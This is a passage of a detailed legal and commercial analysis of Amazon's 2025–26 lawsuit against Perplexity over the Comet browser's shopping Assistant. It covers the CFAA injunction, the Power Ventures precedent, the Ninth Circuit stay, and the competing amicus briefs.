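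Both figures count people who click through from somewhere else, so neither measures what the lawsuit is about. Comet's Assistant works in the customer's own browser and can open Amazon directly. Its requests look like Chrome's, so an outside traffic counter would probably record it as a person. The referral figures still suggest that agents were a small part of online shopping when Amazon sued, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* also called adoption minimal at the time.

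If advertising was the motive, Amazon was worried about future losses. It put its actual damages at a minimum of $260,000, which is about two minutes of its advertising revenue. If agents took over 1% of the viewing that advertisers pay for, Amazon would lose up to about $690 million a year, based on its 2025 advertising revenue.

### The shopping experience

Kaba wrote that Amazon had spent billions of dollars over many years on a store that helps customers find products using reviews, price, availability, delivery speed, return rates and their browsing and shopping history. He wrote that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or recommendations", and that customers may not receive important product information. Amazon added in its complaint that customers lose confidence in its brand when they have a poor experience or doubt that their account is safe.

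Kaba's one concrete example was that Amazon lets customers add a product to an upcoming delivery, but the Assistant did not offer them that option. Adding to a delivery can bring the goods sooner and reduce the number of shipments. The complaint is modest but believable, and Amazon would bear part of the cost because it has to send the extra parcel.

The claim about lost personalisation is less straightforward. The Assistant shops in the customer's own account, so Amazon can still tailor the pages it sends, but the customer may lose the chance to look at them. If the Assistant chooses the first acceptable 12-pack, the customer may never notice a cheaper one further down the page. But the customer may have used the Assistant to avoid looking, and Amazon's pages mix its recommendations with listings that sellers have paid to promote.

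Jassy made a broader criticism on the October 2025 earnings call, saying that many shopping agents gave wrong information about prices, delivery and stock. That is a serious fault in a chatbot that relies on old or incomplete product data. The criticism applies less obviously to the Assistant, which reads the page Amazon has just sent to the customer, although an AI model can misread a page.

Kaba's "may not" is a prediction that Amazon could have tested by giving people and the Assistant the same shopping list and comparing what they paid and how soon the goods arrived. Perplexity stressed in its appeal brief that, after the Assistant had operated for eight months, Amazon had submitted "no declaration from a dissatisfied customer", no survey showing damage to its reputation and no data on lost traffic or sales, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*.

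That is a strong reply, with two qualifications. Perplexity restricted Comet to paying subscribers for almost three of those eight months, so Amazon had few customers to hear from. And if Amazon could not reliably tell the Assistant's orders from others, it could not easily link returns or complaints to them. But Amazon had worked out the agent's fingerprint by August 2025, and it could at least have examined the orders it had already traced. In finding irreparable harm, Chesney pointed to Perplexity's clear intention to continue unless a court stopped it, Search Engine Journal reported. Her finding did not depend on unhappy customers.

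### What Amazon's other decisions suggest about its motive

Amazon was shutting out other companies' software during the same months, mostly through robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the automated programs it does not want and the pages they should avoid. By July 2025 it had listed software from Anthropic and Perplexity, along with Google's Project Mariner, an experimental web agent. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025), Amazon added six more crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) in August, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral. The report appeared two days after Amazon put up its barrier against the Assistant.

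In November, the month it sued Perplexity, Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its robots.txt file, where it lists programs it asks to stay off its site. ChatGPT-User fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and OAI-SearchBot supplies OpenAI's search engine. Amazon had already listed the crawler that collects training material for OpenAI's models. Programs can ignore these requests.

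These blocks weaken Amazon's public argument in one respect. A robots.txt rule applies to a program by name, so it affects only software that identifies itself. OpenAI's programs identified themselves, as Amazon was asking Perplexity's agent to do, and Amazon still blocked them. They also collect public pages and don't enter customers' accounts, so the risk to private data cannot explain the blocks.

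Modern Retail offered advertising as a possible explanation in both of its reports, but there are others. Amazon has an enormous catalogue of prices and reviews, which competitors could use to train AI models or undercut it. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the e-commerce analyst who first noticed the blocks, thought Amazon was trying to protect this data and wanted to build any future AI shopping service itself. Another analyst, Scot Wingo, told Modern Retail Amazon wanted to be the "front door" of online shopping rather than the back end. About 90% of its shoppers begin their searches on Amazon's own site, so it has more to lose than a retailer that depends on others to send it customers. Walmart and eBay had not blocked AI bots in August 2025, and by late November Walmart, Etsy and Target had all made agreements with OpenAI.

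Amazon also had its own shopping chatbot to promote, Rufus, which reached more than 300 million users in 2025 and generated nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales, according to PPC Land. Amazon had tested advertising in Rufus. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), Amazon replaced Rufus in May 2026 with Alexa for Shopping, which answers by default when a customer types certain queries into the search bar. Customers previously had to click an icon to open Rufus.

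Jassy told investors that by October 2026 more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping within a year, and that its American users were spending 50% more per order than other customers. The assistant may not be the cause of the higher spending, since people with larger orders may be more likely to ask for help. According to Digital Commerce 360, Jassy said that Amazon expected to work with outside agents but believed Alexa for Shopping would be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon".

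Perplexity accused Amazon of hypocrisy over another Amazon product, Buy for Me. This AI agent buys goods from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. Perplexity said in its appeal brief that Amazon listed independent shops' products through Buy for Me without the shops' knowledge or permission, and had even listed Perplexity's own merchandise. It argued that a company that does this should not get an injunction against similar conduct, a defence called unclean hands. Amazon had told Chesney in January 2026 that its shopping bot differed from Perplexity's and that the comparison distracted from the real harm, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

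Buy for Me is in tension with Amazon's principle that an agent should respect a seller's decision whether to take part, but it is weaker evidence about advertising. Together with the crawler blocks and Jassy's forecast, it suggests that Amazon wanted to decide which agents shop in its store and preferred its own. Advertising income, customer data, delivery costs and the catalogue are all good reasons to want that control, and the public evidence is not enough to show which of them motivated Amazon. A commercial motive does not make the security risk less real, since Brave found the flaws in Comet independently of Amazon.

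Neither anti-hacking claim depends on Amazon's motive for suing, so Perplexity would not have a defence to unlawful access merely because Amazon also sells ads. Motive matters more to an injunction, because the judge has to weigh hardship and the public interest, and Amazon's commercial reasons for excluding a rival carry less weight than a danger to its customers.

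## The March 2026 order barring the Assistant from Amazon accounts

Judge Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 without deciding why Amazon wanted to keep the Assistant out. She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the 2016 Ninth Circuit decision that Kaba had cited in the letter to Perplexity. Under that decision, a website's owner can bar another company from the site even when the site's users have given the company permission.

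### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures, founded by Steven Vachani, ran Power.com, a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. Users who clicked a button labelled "Yes, I do!" let Power create an event, photo or status on their Facebook profiles, and in many cases Power also caused messages to go to their friends. The campaign generated more than 60,000 emails outside Facebook and an unknown number of messages within it, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the case, *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016).

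Facebook learned of the campaign on 1 December 2008 and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also tried to get Power to join its developer programme and accept the terms, but Power resisted. Facebook then blocked Power's IP address, the number that identifies a computer or network online, and Power switched to other addresses. Facebook sued on 20 December, and Power ended the campaign in late January.

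The court held Power liable under both the CFAA and California's section 502, but only for what it did after receiving the letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was permission to access Facebook's computers. The judges compared clicking the button to letting a friend use one's computer or log in to one's email. Facebook withdrew that permission with its letter, and from then on the users' consent was not enough.

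The judges explained this with the example of a safe deposit box. A customer lends a friend the key to borrow some jewellery. The friend arrives with a shotgun, and the bank throws the friend out and forbids any return. To reach the box now, the friend needs permission from both the customer, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building. Likewise, Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

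The bank has an obvious reason to ban a visitor carrying a shotgun, but the rule doesn't require a reason. The court did not ask whether Facebook had excluded Power to protect its users or to hold back a rival. A judge applying the rule to Amazon could therefore leave aside the argument about advertising.

The Ninth Circuit also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself make anyone liable under the CFAA. Neither does getting around an IP block, because a blocked visitor may not realise that the owner has withdrawn permission. The evidence against Power was much stronger because Facebook had written to the company directly, and Power admitted that it had gone on using Facebook's data without permission.

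These limits made Kaba's letter more important to Amazon's case than the Agent Terms were. Perplexity had never accepted those terms in connection with Comet, but Power does not seem to have had a contract with Facebook either, and it still lost. The two disputes compare as follows.

| | Power and Facebook, 2008–09 | Perplexity and Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What users agreed to | Sharing a promotion with friends | Having the Assistant shop in their accounts |
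| Letter demanding a stop | 1 December 2008 | 31 October 2025, after several earlier objections |
| Technical block | Facebook blocked Power's IP address | Amazon put up a barrier in August |
| What happened next | Power switched IP addresses | The Assistant got in again after a Comet update |
| Cost to the website | Staff time worth more than $5,000 | Staff time worth more than $5,000 |
| Computer that contacted the website | Power's | The shopper's |
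| Purpose of the activity | Advertising Power.com | Buying what the shopper asked for |

The similarities cover nearly everything that the court treated as important in 2016. The differences concern who was acting, and for whom.

### The hearing and the finding of unauthorized access

Chesney heard the two companies' lawyers on Friday 6 March and told them that she would probably grant the injunction. She said she might issue only a brief order "if I do what I'm inclined to do" (Miller, 2026, *Amazon likely to win US injunction blocking Perplexity AI shopping agent*). The appeals court's later opinion recorded that she had indicated it was a close call (Smith, 2026, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*).

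Her written order followed on Monday. It was short and used firm language about the evidence. The decision could still have been close, because the companies disagreed less about how the Assistant worked than about how the law applied to it.

Chesney's central finding on likelihood of success was that Perplexity "accesses" password-protected accounts through Comet with the shopper's permission but without Amazon's. She also found that Perplexity obtains private account information there, which goes to its servers. These findings covered three elements of the federal claim: access, lack of authorization and obtaining information. The appeals court later disagreed with her that Perplexity was the one accessing the accounts.

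She based her reasoning about authorization on *Power Ventures*. She quoted its holding that users' consent was "not sufficient to grant continuing authorization" once the website had expressly withdrawn permission, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Amazon had raised its objections with Srinivas twice in September 2025 and then sent the letter, so it could easily show that Perplexity knew about them. No court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

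Chesney also found "essentially undisputed evidence" that Amazon had spent significantly more than the $5,000 the CFAA requires. The costs included many hours employees spent developing tools to block Comet from private accounts and to detect it in future.

The evidence of these costs was clearer than the law on whether they counted as loss under the CFAA. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had described the Act's definition of loss as focusing on technological harms, such as corrupted files. If only harm of that kind counts, Amazon may not be able to include its engineers' time, because nobody has shown that the Assistant damaged its systems. Chesney acknowledged the question and resolved it in Amazon's favour. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, McCarthy (2026) criticised her for not explaining why.

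The judge had reasonable grounds for the result. The statute's definition of loss expressly includes the cost of responding to an offence, and the Ninth Circuit had counted Facebook's staff time as loss in *Power Ventures*, though that was five years before *Van Buren*. *Van Buren* was also a criminal case, in which no one was suing to recover such costs. McCarthy acknowledged that only a few courts had limited loss to technological harm.

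Loss was easier for Amazon to show under its California claim. The CDAFA has no $5,000 minimum, and courts applying it have long accepted the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion. Amazon needed to be likely to succeed on only one claim, so it could have passed this part of the test even if Chesney had rejected its federal claim for lack of loss.

Chesney did not rule on Amazon's separate claim of computer fraud, so she did not decide whether Perplexity had committed fraud by sending Chrome's user-agent string. Smith noted that Chesney's order left out the claim and that Amazon did not raise it on appeal.

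### Irreparable harm, hardship and the public interest

Chesney based her finding of irreparable harm on Perplexity's clear intention to continue accessing accounts and on decisions by other judges in the same federal district, PPC Land reported. Those judges had held that continued unauthorized access after a cease-and-desist letter is irreparable harm.

Amazon had argued that customer privacy and lost advertising were at stake, but neither is among the judge's reported reasons for finding irreparable harm. *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the warnings about customers' data and the strain on Amazon's advertising systems to Amazon, not to the judge.

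Privacy did matter elsewhere in the order. The transfer of account information to Perplexity helped Amazon show that Perplexity had obtained information, as the CFAA requires, and explains why Chesney ordered Perplexity to destroy data. But she did not need to find that Perplexity had misused or leaked anyone's information, or to decide whether the Assistant reduced Amazon's advertising income.

On hardship, Perplexity mainly argued that it would lose the "first-mover advantage" it had gained in AI-assisted shopping. It also said it would lose users, market share, the chance to improve Comet, and its entire multimillion-dollar investment in the browser.

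Chesney answered that Comet could still reach the rest of the web, because the injunction would bar it only from the password-protected parts of Amazon. She also cited *Disney v. VidAngel*, a 2017 Ninth Circuit case about a film-streaming service, for the principle that harm resulting from illegal conduct "does not merit significant equitable protection".

Her point about the rest of the web is a good answer to the claim that Perplexity would lose its whole investment, since people use Comet for much besides shopping on Amazon. It is a weaker answer to the claim about being first, because a shopping agent that cannot check out in the largest online marketplace is much less useful, and a competitor that made a deal with Amazon could gain customers whom Perplexity might never win back. The principle from *VidAngel* largely answers that concern, but only if Perplexity's conduct was in fact illegal.

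Perplexity argued that an injunction would harm the public by reducing consumer choice and holding back innovation. Chesney gave more weight to the public's interest in protecting computers from unauthorized access. *Federal judge blocks Perplexity's AI browser from making Amazon purchases* (2026), in CyberScoop, described this as an endorsement of Amazon's argument.

Chesney's conclusions on harm, hardship and the public interest therefore all depended heavily on her prediction that Amazon would prove unauthorized access. Perplexity objected on appeal that she had improperly merged the separate tests, PPC Land reported. The objection has merit because the tests exist partly so that a judge considers an injunction's practical effects while the law is still uncertain. Chesney had indicated that the case was close, which was a good reason to look carefully at the effects on Perplexity and its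 users.

### What the order prohibited and required

According to PPC Land, the injunction required Perplexity to:

- stop accessing, or trying to access, Amazon's protected computer systems with AI agents;
- stop using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts so that its agents could get in;
- destroy all copies of the Amazon customer data it had obtained this way, including copies held by its employees, web hosts and other service providers;
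- notify its officers, employees and agents of the order;
- certify in a formal declaration that it had complied, within 30 days of the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the temporary stay.

The order also applied to Perplexity's successors and to anyone acting in concert with the company. According to CyberScoop, the ban also covered helping or instructing others to enter Amazon accounts, or giving them the means to do so. Amazon had asked for similar wording in its complaint. Because the product runs on the shopper's computer, this wording meant that Perplexity could not have complied simply by keeping its own servers away from Amazon's.

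Chesney described the injunction as barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's website, The Fashion Law reported. The Assistant could still have searched public listings and compared prices, but it could not have opened a customer's past orders or completed a purchase in the account. The phrase "protected computer systems" could suggest a ban from the entire store, because in the CFAA's sense it includes the servers that deliver public pages.

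Chesney defined "AI agents" as software "deployed through Perplexity's Comet web browser" that can act on other companies' websites for a user, autonomously or semi-autonomously. The ban therefore did not cover shopping by hand in Comet. Kaba's letter had used a broader definition that was not limited to the browser. Chesney's definition made no exception for an agent that identified itself, so Perplexity could not have brought the Assistant back into customers' accounts merely by changing its user-agent string.

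Perplexity could probably have complied by not sending instructions to the Assistant while the browser displayed an Amazon account page. Shoppers would have kept the browser and finished their orders themselves.

### The bond and the seven-day pause

A plaintiff that wins a preliminary injunction may have to post a bond, money set aside to compensate the defendant if a court later finds that the injunction was wrongly granted. Perplexity asked for a bond of at least $1 billion, based on its market valuation, which Courthouse News put at $21 billion in early 2026.

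Chesney required no bond. She reasoned that the injunction did not threaten Perplexity's entire value or its entire investment in Comet, and she found too little information in the record to estimate the cost of losing access to Amazon accounts alone.

This is a better explanation of why a $1 billion bond was too high than of why no bond was needed. Judges have wide discretion over bonds, though, and Perplexity had based its request on the value of its whole business instead of estimating what Amazon purchases were worth to it. Without a bond, Perplexity would have had little chance of compensation if it had obeyed the injunction for months and then won its appeal.

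Perplexity also asked Chesney to suspend the injunction during the appeal. She refused, for much the same reasons she had granted the injunction, but she paused it for seven days with an administrative stay so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for a longer pause. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold before the seven days ran out.

### What the order left undecided

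Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that the order was temporary, while the two sides argued about whether the shopping agent was legal. Chesney had not held a trial, found Perplexity finally liable or awarded damages, although the headlines of 10 March could suggest that Amazon had won the lawsuit.

The injunction applied only to Perplexity, and only to agents in one browser using the private part of Amazon's website. Perplexity could still send the Assistant to other shops, and other AI companies could still offer their own agents, although they now had reason to worry about a retailer that objected in writing.

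PPC Land concluded more broadly that websites keep the right to decide unilaterally which agents may enter and on what terms. That was a reasonable reading of Chesney's logic, but it overstated her authority, because a district judge's decision does not bind other judges. Cooley more cautiously advised websites to prohibit agents explicitly in their terms and to send cease-and-desist letters. It warned that it was still an open question whether such terms should override an account holder's decision to use an agent.

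### The criticism that the order ignored the shopper's delegate

McCarthy called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The criticism was mainly about what Chesney had left out. In McCarthy's view, the new feature of the case was that the Assistant acts as the user's delegate, and Chesney had gone straight to the conclusion that Amazon could exclude it. Her order contained no discussion of:

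- whether the law should treat an AI agent like a browser or like a human assistant who uses someone's login;
- whether the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, was relevant;
- whether users have an interest of their own in choosing who may act for them;
- whether carrying out a user's instructions differs from scraping, the automated collection of data from a website.

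McCarthy gave the example of a shopper who wants a toaster for under $100 with wide slots for bagels. The shopper may log in to Amazon, read the reviews and buy one. McCarthy asked why, if the law allows that, the shopper may not have software do the same thing. Power, by contrast, had built a competing service, copied Facebook users' information into it and used their contacts to advertise itself. A Comet user is still the one shopping and has handed over part of the work.

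Law professor Orin Kerr argued in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) that a person who borrows someone's login shares the account holder's authorization only while acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr had developed this test for shared passwords in 2016 and compared it to the rules for physical keys. An employee given a house key to feed the owner's pets has permission to enter only for that purpose.

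The test would probably protect the Assistant's purchase of a toaster that the shopper asked for. It might not protect Perplexity if the company used the shopper's login to collect information for its own purposes. Under the test, Chesney would have had to ask what the Assistant was doing in the account and for whom, which is close to what McCarthy wanted. But the test is Kerr's proposal, and the Ninth Circuit had taken a different approach in *Power Ventures*, where the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook objected.

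McCarthy also called the reasoning about the public interest circular. As McCarthy described it, Amazon prohibits the agent, which makes its access unauthorized, and the public interest in preventing unauthorized access then supports the prohibition. McCarthy wrote that Chesney did not need to turn the case into an antitrust trial but had a duty at least to consider how it differed from *Power Ventures*.

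McCarthy noted hints in the order that Chesney had discussed some of these issues with the lawyers at the hearing, so its brevity does not prove that she ignored them. McCarthy also wanted courts to distinguish malicious automation from "disclosed, user-directed software". The Assistant is directed by its user, but Amazon's central complaint was that Perplexity did not disclose it. An order based on this distinction could still have gone against Perplexity, or it could have allowed the Assistant back in if it identified itself.

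### How far *Power Ventures* bound the judge

The best defence of Chesney is that, as a district judge in California, she had to follow the Ninth Circuit's published decisions. Under one of them, *Power Ventures*, users' consent does not suffice after a website has withdrawn its permission, and Amazon had withdrawn it repeatedly and in writing. McCarthy, who thinks *Power Ventures* was a bad decision, conceded that anyone familiar with the CFAA would have expected this outcome, because a login combined with a cease-and-desist letter had almost always meant a violation.

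Perplexity's conduct did little to encourage a judge to look for an exception. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* described the facts as "not especially favorable" to the company. In the case before Chesney, Perplexity had continued after a written demand to stop, and its agent had got past a technical barrier. Smith noted that the parties disputed whether Perplexity had knowingly altered the agent's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it.

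This defence works well for authorization but does not cover the whole order. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit cancelled Facebook's injunction and told the trial judge to reconsider the remedies, so it did not hold that a website is entitled to an injunction whenever it proves a violation. The decisions Chesney cited on irreparable harm came from other district judges, whom she did not have to follow. She could have said more about hardship and the public interest, and considered a narrower injunction that let the Assistant in if it identified itself.

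*Power Ventures* also left the question of access open. The judges in 2016 focused on whether Power had permission and, as Smith observed, assumed without discussion that it had accessed Facebook's computers. Such an assumption does not bind later courts, so Chesney could have asked whether a company accesses Amazon's computers when only the shopper's browser communicates with them. The appeals court later distinguished *Power Ventures* partly on this ground.

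## The stay and the arguments on appeal, March to June 2026

### How the Ninth Circuit kept the order from taking effect

Chesney's order was due to take effect on Tuesday 17 March. That day Circuit Judges Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay suspended it and said a more permanent decision would follow, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). According to PPC Land, the court first issued an administrative stay, which keeps things as they are while judges read the papers. It then stayed the order for the length of the appeal and put the case on a fast schedule.

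Judges normally consider whether an appeal has a good chance of succeeding before they grant a stay for its full length, so getting one was encouraging for Perplexity, though it didn't bind the three judges who later heard the case. Under the stay, shoppers could keep using the Assistant in their Amazon accounts, and Perplexity didn't have to destroy the customer data it held, which it couldn't have undone if it won the appeal.

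Perplexity built its appeal on an argument it had made when it asked for the stay. It had told the court that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers" was by people using Comet.

### Perplexity's case: only the shopper enters

Perplexity filed its opening brief on 1 April. It argued that Amazon would probably fail on every element of the federal claim, beginning with access. It wrote that when a person opens Amazon in Comet on her own computer, Perplexity is no more accessing Amazon than Apple is when a person uses Safari.

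The evidence on this point favored Perplexity. Amazon's own expert had conceded in the district court that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com", and that the data went to the user's browser before it went to Perplexity. After that, the companies were arguing mainly about whether the route of the traffic legally determines who has accessed a computer.

Perplexity's account of access also affects the question of intent, because the CFAA covers only intentional access. Perplexity argues that any intention to enter an Amazon account is the shopper's. The shopper chooses to visit Amazon, logs in normally and clicks a tab to switch on the Assistant, while Perplexity supplies the same software for every website. The Comet update of August 2025 is the biggest problem for this argument. If Perplexity wrote the update to get past Amazon's barrier, as Amazon alleges, it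 had Amazon accounts specifically in mind.

Perplexity also argued that, even if the judges decided it had accessed the accounts, the account holders had authorized the Assistant "to access their own private information" for shopping. It distinguished *Power Ventures* by saying that Power had reached other people's private information without their agreement, whereas the Assistant sees only its user's own information. That difference is real, but the 2016 judges based their decision on Facebook's refusal, which they held overrode the consent of Power's own users.

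Perplexity could also point to the trial judge's doubts. At the March hearing, Chesney suggested that the CFAA perhaps should not cover Perplexity's conduct and that shoppers should be free to use such assistants. PPC Land reported that she described herself as "kind of stuck" with a statute broad enough to catch people who may be doing something beneficial. Her discomfort was not in itself a legal error, since she had followed the law as she understood it, but it helped Perplexity argue that the statute's wording did not require her ruling.

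### Amazon's case: Perplexity's servers do the steering

Amazon answered on 22 April. It called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of federal and state law and said a robust record supported the injunction (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

Amazon replied to the Safari comparison that Perplexity's servers instruct the agent to "purposefully navigate" the store through the shopper's computer. It wrote that Perplexity could therefore no more deny access than an arsonist could blame the postman for delivering a mail bomb. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quoted this passage and Perplexity's response in May that Amazon had reduced users to "mere deliverymen" when they are the ones who activate and direct the Assistant.

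Amazon's point is stronger than its analogy. Apple doesn't decide which link a Safari user will click, but when a shopper asks the Assistant for a 12-pack, Perplexity's servers determine which pages, fields and buttons to use, and they receive pictures of the account as they go. The shopper may not be looking at the screen. If a technician took remote control of a friend's laptop and placed an order in the friend's account, most people would say the technician had been in the account.

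A rule based only on the route of the traffic would also protect real hackers. If a thief plants software on someone's computer and uses it to enter that person's bank account, only the victim's machine contacts the bank, but the thief has still accessed the bank's computers. Perplexity can answer that the shopper asked the software to act and the victim did not. That is a good answer, but it relies on the shopper having directed the software, not on the path the data took.

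Amazon's other main argument was that a customer cannot authorize a third party that Amazon has refused. At the June hearing, it told the judges that existing precedent clearly bars unauthorized access to password-protected accounts (Swift, 2026, *Amazon, Perplexity case a test of ability to fit agentic AI*). If Perplexity had accessed anything, this was Amazon's safest argument, because *Power Ventures* was a binding decision on very similar facts.

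IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, questioned whether Amazon had really refused permission. It pointed out that Facebook's letter had plainly ended Power's permission, whereas Amazon's left Perplexity free to continue if it did so transparently. The letter's wording partly supports this reading, since Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop using its agents "to covertly intrude" into the store. If Amazon was offering conditional permission, Perplexity's fault looks more like breaking a website's terms, which the 2016 judges said is not enough for liability.

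The criticism shows that Amazon could have written a clearer letter, but that criticism probably would not have saved Perplexity if the judges had found access. By its own account, Amazon had told Perplexity in August 2025 that it could not deploy the Assistant in the store, and Amazon then put up a technical barrier. Perplexity also never took up the offer to operate openly.

### Two briefs about tools other than Comet

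On 8 April two coalitions filed amicus briefs for Perplexity. EFF filed one on behalf of itself, Mozilla, the open AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. EFF explained how Comet works and argued that only the user "enters" an Amazon computer in the sense the Supreme Court used in *Van Buren*. It said this point alone required the judges to reverse the order.

EFF also argued that a public product page doesn't become password-protected when a logged-in user views it. Otherwise, the public LinkedIn profiles in *hiQ* would have become password-protected whenever a LinkedIn member viewed them. The reasoning is sound, and it would protect much of the Assistant's searching and comparing, but not its use of the checkout or a list of past orders, which require a login.

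The longest part of the EFF brief covers the effects on other software and on competition. EFF wrote that if a website can use an anti-hacking law against the maker of a browsing tool it dislikes, it could forbid password managers, screen readers and other aids for people with disabilities. As an example, it cited Facebook's 2020 threat to hold the developers of the Friendly Social Browser liable under state and federal anti-hacking laws for a tool that changed the experience of visiting Facebook.

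The warning about password managers and screen readers is plausible. Both work inside logged-in accounts, and under *Power Ventures* a website can withdraw permission by letter without a good reason. But a website would have less to gain from excluding these tools than from excluding an AI shopping agent, and a screen reader leaves every choice to its user.

On competition, EFF cited research by Charles Duan on airlines' use of the CFAA against fare-comparison services. Weakening those services let airlines raise some fares by more than 20%, costing travellers an estimated $7.3 billion a year. EFF saw the same danger in Amazon's case because Amazon's assistant, Rufus, covered only products sold on Amazon, while Comet could compare shops. The airline comparison is weaker than it looks because Chesney's order covered only customers' accounts, so it would have harmed a rival shopping service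 but not a price-comparison service.

The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is about journalists and academic researchers. They often study large platforms with software that works as Comet does, through the browsers of volunteers. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, gave several examples:

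- The Citizen Browser Project built a browser through which people could share what Facebook and YouTube showed them.
- Researchers studying extremist videos on YouTube used a browser extension that recorded what willing participants watched.
- The plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Sessions* wanted to create fictitious profiles on housing and job websites, to test whether the sites discriminated by race or gender.
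- New York University's Ad Observatory distributed an extension with which Facebook users could report the political advertisements they saw when logged in. Meta, Facebook's owner, threatened legal action.

The Ad Observatory is the closest match to Comet. Its software ran in the user's browser, inside a logged-in account and with the user's consent. It sent information to a third party, and the platform objected. Under Chesney's reasoning, a letter from Meta could have made the project a likely violation of federal law.

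The ACLU's main legal claim was that such a service "stands in the user's shoes". It argued that, for the purposes of the CFAA, only the user acts, with the tool's assistance. It cited *Power Ventures* in support, but under that decision users' consent protects a service only until the website objects.

The ACLU's objection to giving a letter that effect is more persuasive. The ACLU wrote that liability based on a cease-and-desist letter would let private companies define the scope of a crime, a power they could use against research that embarrassed them. It cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear that X would sue them. The survey measured fear of lawsuits in general, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from anti-hacking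 laws.

### Publishers on Amazon's side

Two trade associations for news publishers filed briefs supporting Amazon on 29 April. The Software & Information Industry Association filed another, according to Ground News' *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*.

The News/Media Alliance (2026) represents more than 2,200 US publishers, many of which put articles behind a paywall or require readers to register. It argued that advertising, subscriptions and licences depend on knowing whether a visitor is a person or a bot. It accepted that the CFAA doesn't cover public pages, but agreed with Amazon that customers cannot "pass along" their access to a company that the website has expressly refused, because the right to authorize access belongs to the site's owner.

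On innovation, the Alliance replied that readers may use an agent once the website and the agent's maker have an agreement. That would give the website a veto, as the Alliance intended. It described this arrangement as the way for the technology to develop "securely and fairly".

The Alliance also proposed that a bot has no authorization if a website expressly requires bots to identify themselves and the bot misidentifies itself at the point where the site controls access. This rule would suit a program that invents a person to open an account. It fits the Assistant less well, because the customer already has a genuine account and logs in personally. The Alliance's description of the system is also doubtful. It wrote that Perplexity's bot runs on Perplexity's servers and obtains information from Amazon's, but did not reconcile this with the concession by Amazon's expert.

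The Alliance agreed with the ACLU that officials had sometimes stretched computer-crime laws to use them against the press, and gave two examples. In 2019 the city of Fullerton, California, sued local bloggers for opening files that it had left publicly accessible, and in 2023 police in Marion County raided a weekly newspaper that had received a screenshot of someone's driving record. The Alliance argued that Amazon's case was different because Perplexity wanted to enter protected pages for commercial purposes after Amazon had told it to stop.

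Researchers could rely on that distinction only if it were part of the law. The provision Amazon relied on applies whether or not the defendant had a commercial purpose, and it has no exception for journalism. If a letter is enough to make Perplexity's access unauthorized, a letter to the Ad Observatory would be too, unless a court read the First Amendment as a limit.

Digital Content Next, whose members include the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and the BBC's commercial production arm, focused on financial harm to publishers. It told the court that an agent disguised as a subscriber makes a publisher's audience figures unreliable, and that the publisher Salon had lost a mid-sized advertising buyer worried about non-human visitors. It also feared that an agent with one subscriber's login could extract everything that subscriber can access and repackage it for the agent's maker (quoted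 in Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*).

The fear about copying is serious, but it concerns a different use of the same technology. An agent that buys batteries gives Amazon a sale, while one that copies a newspaper's archive gives the newspaper nothing and may replace the subscription. A court could treat copying as unauthorized without treating shopping the same way, for example by using Kerr's test of whether the agent was acting for the account holder.

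Digital Content Next also cited Amazon's Buy for Me as an example of good conduct. According to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026), the group wrote that Buy for Me identifies itself, doesn't use customers' login credentials and follows websites' instructions to crawlers. This shows that an agent can identify itself, but not that the Assistant could have done its job the same way, because shopping in a customer's own account requires the customer's login.

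The publishers have a financial interest in the outcome. MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban* reported that Digital Content Next told the court a win for Perplexity would undo an emerging market in which AI companies pay for content. Perplexity's supporters also had interests of their own, since Mozilla makes a browser and one of EFF's co-signers represents businesses that collect public web data.

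### The hearing in Seattle

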